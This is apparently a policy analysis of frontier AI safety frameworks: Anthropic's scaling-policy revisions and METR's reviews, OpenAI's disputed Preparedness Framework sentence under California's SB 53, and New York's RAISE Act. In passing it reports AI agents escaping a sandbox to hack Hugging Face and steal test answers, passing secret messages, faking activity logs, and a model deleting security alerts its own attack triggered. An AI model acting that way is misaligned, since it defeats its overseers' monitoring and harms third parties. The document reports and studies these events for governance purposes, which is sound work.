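On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed what the ASL-3 security standard required. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since March, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

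A clarification should not change how the policy applies to any case, so it helps to apply both wordings to four hypothetical employees who want to steal the model.

| Employee | Must the safeguards cover this under 2.1? | Under 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable engineer working for a foreign government | No | No |
| A very capable engineer who plans to sell the model to criminals | Yes | No |
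| A clerk with few technical skills whom a foreign government has bribed | Yes | No |
| A clerk with few technical skills who acts alone | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four cases changed, so the edit loosened the standard. Anthropic could reply that the old text never covered the middle two cases, and the changelog's remark that others were not "explicitly" excluded is consistent with that. But readers normally assume that a rule with an exception for one narrow group applies to everyone else.

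Anthropic did announce the change and give reasons. It argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that so few employees could steal the model that they did not affect the risk much. In the first argument, Anthropic overlooks the possibility that one thief could post the model online, where large numbers of people could then use it unguarded. The second argument is stronger, although insider controls usually exist to watch small groups with exceptional access. Anthropic also did not state in the changelog whether its security met the older wording at the time. If it did not, the company would have had to delay Opus 4, release it in breach of the policy, or change the policy.

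### What version 3.0 gave up

Until February 2026, the policy's central promise was that, whatever other companies did, Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says of the measures on the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

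The new version added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment and safeguards, though these are "not hard commitments". It also added risk reports, published every three to six months, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and make its decisions more transparent. Zhu's comparison showed that the company's account left out many of the changes.

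Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this "has not yet arisen". Earlier versions had also warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so it could have waited until it needed to revise them. The best defence of acting early is that a company that abandons a promise under competitive pressure appears never to have meant it.

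Under the current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross a threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If two careful rivals and one careless one were close behind, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its rivals would not all be careful. Anthropic gave the presence of a careless rival close behind as its reason for rewriting the policy. Version 3.1 added that the company may also pause in other circumstances, but did not require it to.

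The writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, maintained that making such specific commitments had been a mistake. The think tank GovAI took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers preferred an honest admission of what a company cannot do to a promise it will break. They welcomed the new reports but noted that they still relied largely on what the company chose to say about itself, and worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

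GovAI's point about honesty is good, but it assumes Anthropic would have broken the old promise. While the promise stood, an employee who thought a model too dangerous could point to a sentence that forbade its release. Under version 3.0, that employee has to argue that the benefits do not justify the risk, and the chief executive and the officer decide who is right.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to meet

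Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company fears that such a model could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and even greater acceleration looks likely.

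Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, progress normally multiplies a model's effective scale by nine each year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently). Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the doubled rate is 81-fold growth in one year.

Anthropic has amended this threshold twice since February 2026. It called the changes in version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory" but admitted that some were "substantive". Version 3.4 then covered a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools double the pace of research but a chip shortage halves it, so progress continues at its old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. This reading fits the threshold's purpose, since it is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It also rules out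 one argument a critic could have made that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, a week after the change took effect.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the policy's illustrative baseline, that means growth of about 76-fold a year against the required 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant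 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

This doubt would probably have been enough under the rule that Anthropic applied to Opus 4. If an outside evaluator finds it plausible that a company has crossed a threshold, the company can hardly make an affirmative case that it is far from it. But version 3.4 counts the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is, so doubt alone is no longer enough.

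Anthropic made that determination a few months later, telling investors on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In an earlier amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic had admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. That is a good reason to act on forecasts, and a company trying to avoid its own threshold would be unlikely to volunteer it. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts. METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions, and the filing does not identify the models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects.

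Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, to logging all critical AI development and having AI search the logs for threats, to systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and to outside review of the results, but it does not oblige the company to stop. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy's plan for this threshold does not include such a pause. Pausing releases also does little by itself to address automated research, which takes place inside the company with models that the public may never use.

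### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic keeps some of its commitments in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it introduced in December 2025, just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and leaves statutory requirements to separate documents like this one. For example, the policy uses the term "catastrophic risk" "in its plain meaning" rather than as the California law defines it. The compliance framework covered cyberattacks at its launch, and version 3.0 of the policy dropped that category two months later.

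The division has a practical justification, because a company's lawyers would probably remove the ambitious parts of a voluntary policy if a court could enforce them. But it also means that anyone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised must read two documents and follow commitments that move between them, as some promises about security audits did in February 2026. The board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, in consultation with the Trust, but this rule doesn't cover the compliance framework, whose first three versions Anthropic has withdrawn.

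*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called the compliance framework a weaker alternative with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". The omission matters because Anthropic uses its most capable models internally before it releases them. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied that both the compliance framework and version 3.0 were necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for the California law and its strict biological safeguards. These decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not address Calvin's objection, which was about what Anthropic has bound itself to do.

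### What METR saw and what it concluded

According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's 186-page report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in the company's classifiers, which are among the safeguards adopted for Opus 4, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. During that time one of Anthropic's main protections was weaker than the company believed, and the public learned of this only because the company reported it.

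In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes to wording and method after hearing Anthropic's comments.

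Anthropic argues that risk is low because its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the tests had missed it. These claims are meant to back each other up, so that any one of them could be wrong without disaster.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the alignment training and the safeguards, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had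 been one.

Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities stops holding as capabilities grow, and three weeks later Anthropic announced that it expected them to grow twice as fast as before. The reviewers' doubt about the methods matters even more, because if the same tests would have produced the same report about a more dangerous model, the report's conclusion is weak evidence that this one is safe.

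### Should a developer interpret its own policy?

The best argument for leaving interpretation to the developer is that nobody else knows enough. Anthropic has the training data, the internal logs and the forecasts, and it can act within days. It has also reached conclusions that were inconvenient for itself, about Opus 4 in 2025 and about automated research in 2026. An outside judge would lack settled methods too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers still have no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to verify.

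The main argument against letting the developer interpret its own policy is that the same two people interpret it, decide whether to proceed and propose any changes to the rules. A strict reading costs the company money, and Anthropic can amend a rule shortly before it would apply, as it did with the security standard in 2025. Even people acting in good faith, if they want to release a model, will find the case for a narrower standard more persuasive in the week before the launch than a year earlier.

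Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy itself suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei made a related point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), writing that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. So far, Anthropic's policy relies on the company being willing to do this.

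### What an outside reviewer can change

METR has had some influence on what Anthropic publishes. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, received a revised version within three weeks of the original, and expected the public text to follow it. The same thing happened in May with the first risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic rewrote its argument in both cases, but METR could not make it change what it did with the model.

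The terms have since improved. For its November review of the automated research section, METR received extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. In September, Amodei had promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

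Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial stake in the company, or who are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there, but it does not bar friends or people who share an office building. None of this shows that METR has been lenient, and its October review does not read as lenient, but readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust that METR is independent.

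Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks reviewers should publish as much of the evidence as they can instead of delivering verdicts. Outside scientists could then judge both the company and the reviewer, and rival developers could copy the methods that work. This would give a reviewer without legal powers more influence, because evidence that anyone can examine is harder for a company to dismiss than one organisation's opinion. But this depends on how much the company lets the reviewer publish, and in November the redactions covered the forecasts that mattered most.

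Timing also limits the reviewers. Under the policy's full procedure, the chief executive and the officer approve a risk report and then send it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so the company may already be acting on the decision before they respond. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Even then, the chief executive and the officer could decide whether a model goes ahead before the reviewers had reported.

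## OpenAI and California: a disputed sentence in a safety framework

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. In early February, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, and within days the Midas Project accused the company of breaking its framework. The accusation depended on one sentence in the framework that OpenAI now called ambiguous.

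### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 was a compromise. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, which, as Mission Local recounts, would have required annual audits by outside firms and a kill switch for models. SB 53 requires neither and relies mainly on public disclosure.

Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single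 incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. But the company chooses the approach, and the law does not specify where a threshold should lie or which safeguards the company should apply when a model crosses it.

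The company can also change its framework at any time without permission. If the change is "material", which the law does not define, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a safeguard on the day it releases a model and wait 30 days to publish its reasons.

Developers may not make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. This ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to comply has no similar exemption. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape liability for saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

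### Penalties, definitions and federal rules

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to misleading statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. The law does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that used a model for a month without a promised safeguard would have committed one violation or thirty. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law protects employees who work on safety incidents from retaliation if they report a suspected breach to the Attorney General, but nobody can make the Attorney General bring a case.

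By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It should aim for definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The department only advises, so the legislature would have to make any change. Its review does not cover the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "material modification", which are more likely to cause disputes about what a framework requires.

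The law lets developers follow federal rules in place of one of its requirements, the duty to report critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document satisfies the state's reporting duty as long as it does so, and violates state law if it does not. The office must withdraw the designation if the document no longer qualifies. The act provides no such substitute for the duty to follow a framework, although no part of the act applies where federal law preempts it.

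### OpenAI's framework and the people who apply it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, above which a model needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, above which it also needs them during development. The framework defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's figures.

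An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the group's members and makes the final decisions, with or without the group's advice. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The advisory group makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a particular model, but the text names nobody to interpret its other provisions. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, and the leadership decides whether to adopt the changes.

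SB 53 made it possible for a court to overrule OpenAI's interpretation of its framework. If the Attorney General sued over a breach, the court would have to decide what the company had promised.

### Two readings of one sentence

OpenAI announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model, that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three of the tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs.

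One sentence in the framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at that level, and cites an appendix that describes those safeguards. OpenAI might, for example, have a second AI system supervise the model's actions, or restrict the model's internet access.

The Midas Project argued that High cybersecurity capability alone triggered this requirement, and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards apply only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous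 and promised to make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions.

OpenAI was already monitoring the model's behavior inside the company, but not in real time, and it acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. The interpretation of the disputed sentence therefore mattered, but The Midas Project would still have had to show that the internal use was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define.

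### What the text supports

The layout of the framework's table gives OpenAI's reading some support. One column describes each capability's risks, and the next lists "risk-specific" safeguards. Only one of the cybersecurity risks involves a model acting against its developer, and the description of that risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If each safeguard is meant for a risk in the neighbouring column, the misalignment safeguards are meant for this one, and a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

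But the sentence does not mention autonomy. It already has one condition, that the deployment be internal and large-scale, so whoever wrote it could easily have added a second. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The appendix that the sentence cites is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI could use, alone or together, to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. The first is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is long-range autonomy tests. On OpenAI's reading, this claim would have almost no use, because a model without autonomy would never have triggered the requirement. The appendix describes its examples as illustrative, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that OpenAI originally expected to examine autonomy after a model had reached the High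 threshold, as one way of meeting the requirement.

The two readings therefore lead to much the same result when OpenAI knows how autonomous a model is.

| What OpenAI knows about a model with High cybersecurity capability | If capability alone triggers the safeguards | If autonomy must also be present |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tests show that it has long-range autonomy | OpenAI must apply safeguards | OpenAI must apply safeguards |
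| Reliable tests show that it does not | OpenAI can meet the requirement by presenting those tests | No requirement |
| No reliable test exists | OpenAI must apply other safeguards | OpenAI's own judgement decides |

GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the last row. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

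### Purpose and earlier practice

According to the framework, a model that is skilled at hacking and can act autonomously would be so dangerous because it could bypass the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. (A sandbox is a closed environment in which a model can run without reaching other systems.) A model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to do this, so OpenAI's reading would serve the framework's purpose well if the company could measure autonomy. But it could not, and the safeguards exist partly to protect against mistakes about what a model can do.

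The system card contains evidence on both sides. In one hacking exercise, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that collected security alerts, and deleted the alerts its attack had set off. OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers watched the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But GPT-5.3-Codex failed the hardest exercises on evading defences and solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular.

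Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability", and OpenAI's argument for leaving out the safeguards relied largely on inability. However, Apollo used short tasks in which it told the model to cause damage, so its tests do not show that the model could sabotage research undetected.

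No earlier case shows how OpenAI applied the sentence, because no earlier model had reached High in cybersecurity. An outside reader's forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, qualified with "probably". That reader found the Midas Project's interpretation more natural but was not certain of it.

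OpenAI's handling of thresholds is stronger evidence. It applied the safeguards against misuse to GPT-5.3-Codex when it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, but left out the safeguards against misalignment when it could not reliably measure the model's autonomy. OpenAI may have had better grounds for confidence about autonomy, but it did not explain why it treated uncertainty as a reason for safeguards in one case and not in the other. On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text and OpenAI's caution about misuse better, though OpenAI's reading is not absurd.

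### May a drafter settle its own ambiguity?

OpenAI announced its interpretation in the system card for the model that benefited from it, writing that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. That may well be true, since people often notice an ambiguity only when they have to apply a rule. But by then, the stricter reading would have forced OpenAI to build the safeguards or restrict its own use of the model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

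Contract law has a rule for such cases, called *contra proferentem*. If a court cannot resolve an ambiguity by other means, it reads the words against the party that wrote them. California's Civil Code includes a version of this rule. Courts often apply it to insurance policies, because the insurer writes the policy and the customer can only accept or refuse it. The rule gives drafters a reason to write clearly and prevents them from benefiting from their own ambiguity.

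A safety framework is not a contract, and the public gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for it. The reasons for *contra proferentem* still apply, since OpenAI chose every word and outsiders could not negotiate the wording. A defence lawyer would object that courts are reluctant to penalise anyone under an unclear rule, because people deserve fair warning of what the law forbids. This objection carries less weight when the defendant wrote the rule and could have corrected it at any time. A court might not need *contra proferentem*, which is a last resort, because the appendix already points towards the stricter reading.

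Companies should be able to clarify their frameworks, because some ambiguities only appear in use, but a clarification that loosens a requirement should apply only to later models. The PEFC Council did something similar when it applied its guideline on consensus only to forest schemes that sought endorsement afterwards. Under this rule, OpenAI could have published its intended meaning in February, followed the stricter reading for GPT-5.3-Codex, and used the looser one for its next model.

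SB 53 does not require this. OpenAI would probably have complied with the law if it had deleted the sentence before deploying the model internally and published the new text with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because, he said, the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as the company does not violate the plan or lie about it.

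### What California has done since

When Nolan asked about the accusation in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office was increasing its expertise at the time through what Attorney General Rob Bonta called an AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Nine months later, Bonta sued OpenAI over different events.

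In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, apparently to steal the answers to the test. At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a subpoena demanding information from OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

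The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for capped penalties, while the older laws let a court order a company to change its conduct. An unfair competition claim can also rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The Midas Project made similar allegations in February. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is true, even the one official who can enforce SB 53 has had difficulty finding out whether OpenAI kept its promises.

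Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, and those that have sued have also used the unfair competition law. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

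At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services interpreted another part of the law, telling legislators that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory incident report. If nobody has been hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, a developer has to report an incident only if a model used deception to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

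KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treated the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The incident might therefore have met the definition, depending on what counts as a material increase in risk. Other developers can also infer from Snow's answer that they may not have to report a similar escape.

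### A new framework without the sentence

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI names this document as its framework under SB 53. The document's second tier for hacking ability repeats most of the old High threshold, but nothing in it corresponds to the disputed sentence. OpenAI promises to implement "appropriate safety mitigations" and to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and it applies the process to internal use "in some cases".

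OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, while its legal department oversees changes to the new framework. Material updates go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and in September it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework. The rewrite may settle what the disputed sentence means. But if a future model reaches High in cybersecurity and OpenAI omits the misalignment safeguards, the company could argue that it has broken no promise in the document that SB 53 requires it to follow. For the February release, a court would first have to establish which text was OpenAI's statutory framework at the time.

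OpenAI's earlier promises still have some legal force, though. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI described a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework and knowingly did not implement it, the Attorney General could argue that the description was misleading.

### Do binding frameworks become vaguer?

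A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to run a named autonomy test before any large-scale internal use of a model, and another promises "appropriate" evaluation. If both skip the test, only the first has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers will probably suggest the vaguer wording for the next version. SB 53 would allow this because it requires companies to describe their approach but sets no minimum level of detail.

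OpenAI's new framework fits this pattern, but it doesn't prove that the law caused the change. A document that has to satisfy both California and the EU might be general for that reason alone. Vague wording also predates the law. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title before SB 53 took effect, and companies were already weakening commitments without announcing it.

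The small penalty is somewhat reassuring. $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. If a company had a one-in-ten chance of missing a promised test, and a court counted the miss as a single violation, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, too little to justify rewriting a framework. Subpoenas, bad publicity and suits under older laws cost more, but companies faced those before SB 53.

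Vague promises also carry a legal risk. A company whose framework requires a named test can prove that it ran the test, but if the framework requires "appropriate" safeguards, a court may decide afterwards what was appropriate, perhaps by looking at what more careful rivals did. A cautious company might therefore prefer the precise promise. However, this risk depends on the Attorney General bringing such cases and on courts deciding them, and until that happens the company itself decides what "appropriate" means.

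Keeping two documents partly addresses the worry, because a company can keep making ambitious promises in the voluntary one while the statutory one stays cautious. Researchers and employees still have the detail they use, but most of it no longer binds the company. To make the statutory document more specific, someone other than the company would have to set its minimum content. California did not provide for this, but New York's RAISE Act comes closer by giving an agency power to write some of the detail.

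## New York and Congress: giving an agency power to write the detail

A legislature can pass a law in general terms and authorise a public agency to make rules under it. A valid rule binds companies much as the statute does. For example, if a statute requires "appropriate" safeguards, the agency can issue a rule listing them. A developer can argue against the rule before the agency adopts it and sue afterwards, but it can no longer rely on its own reading of "appropriate". New York has given an agency rulemaking power over frontier AI, and Congress is considering proposals that would create a national regulator.

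### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

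New York and California now have similar requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and both states define catastrophic risk the same way. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalties in New York fell during negotiations. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists them as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the original text, and $1 million and $3 million in the governor's announcement.

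The larger difference is who supervises developers. New York's original bill gave the Attorney General access to developers' unredacted safety protocols. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, receives developers' reports and oversees the law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The office can enforce some provisions against large developers, and the Attorney General can enforce others. The public can also report incidents to the office. Like its Californian counterpart, the office may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's.

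The office may also adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, which leaves it free to adopt none. The legislature had finished its part by early December 2026. The department had a little over nine months between the signing and the start date to set up the office and its reporting channels and to decide which rules it needed. Where there is no rule on 1 January, developers will have to apply the statute's general words themselves, as they do in California.

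### What a New York rule could settle

New York's definition of a critical safety incident, like California's, excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit" it. After the Hugging Face hack, it remained unclear which tests this exception covers.

New York's office could decide in advance when a test is "designed to elicit" deception. It might propose that a test qualifies only if the developer's written plan named deception beforehand. Developers could object that useful tests often reveal behaviour nobody planned for, and outside evaluators could submit examples. If the office adopted the rule anyway, a company whose hacking test produced unexpected deception could not use the exception. The office would still have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

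The state's courts limit how far such rules can go. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the agency had weighed health against business interests without guidance from the legislature. In 2014, the court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. A rule on what an incident report must contain would probably survive, but courts would be more likely to strike down a rule limiting how much help with weapons a model may give to novices, because the act requires developers to set out their own approach to risk.

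### The steps of federal rulemaking

A federal agency that wants to make a binding rule normally follows the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946:

1. The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. The White House usually reviews important proposals first.
2. Anyone may comment, commonly for 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency publishes the final rule, explains it and answers the significant comments. If the final text departs too far from what commenters could have expected, the agency needs another round. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days after publication.
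4. A person or company that the rule harms can ask a court to set it aside. Judges check whether the agency had the authority, followed the procedure and gave adequate reasons. They don't ask whether they would have chosen the same rule.

New York's procedure is similar, with a comment period of at least 60 days for most rules.

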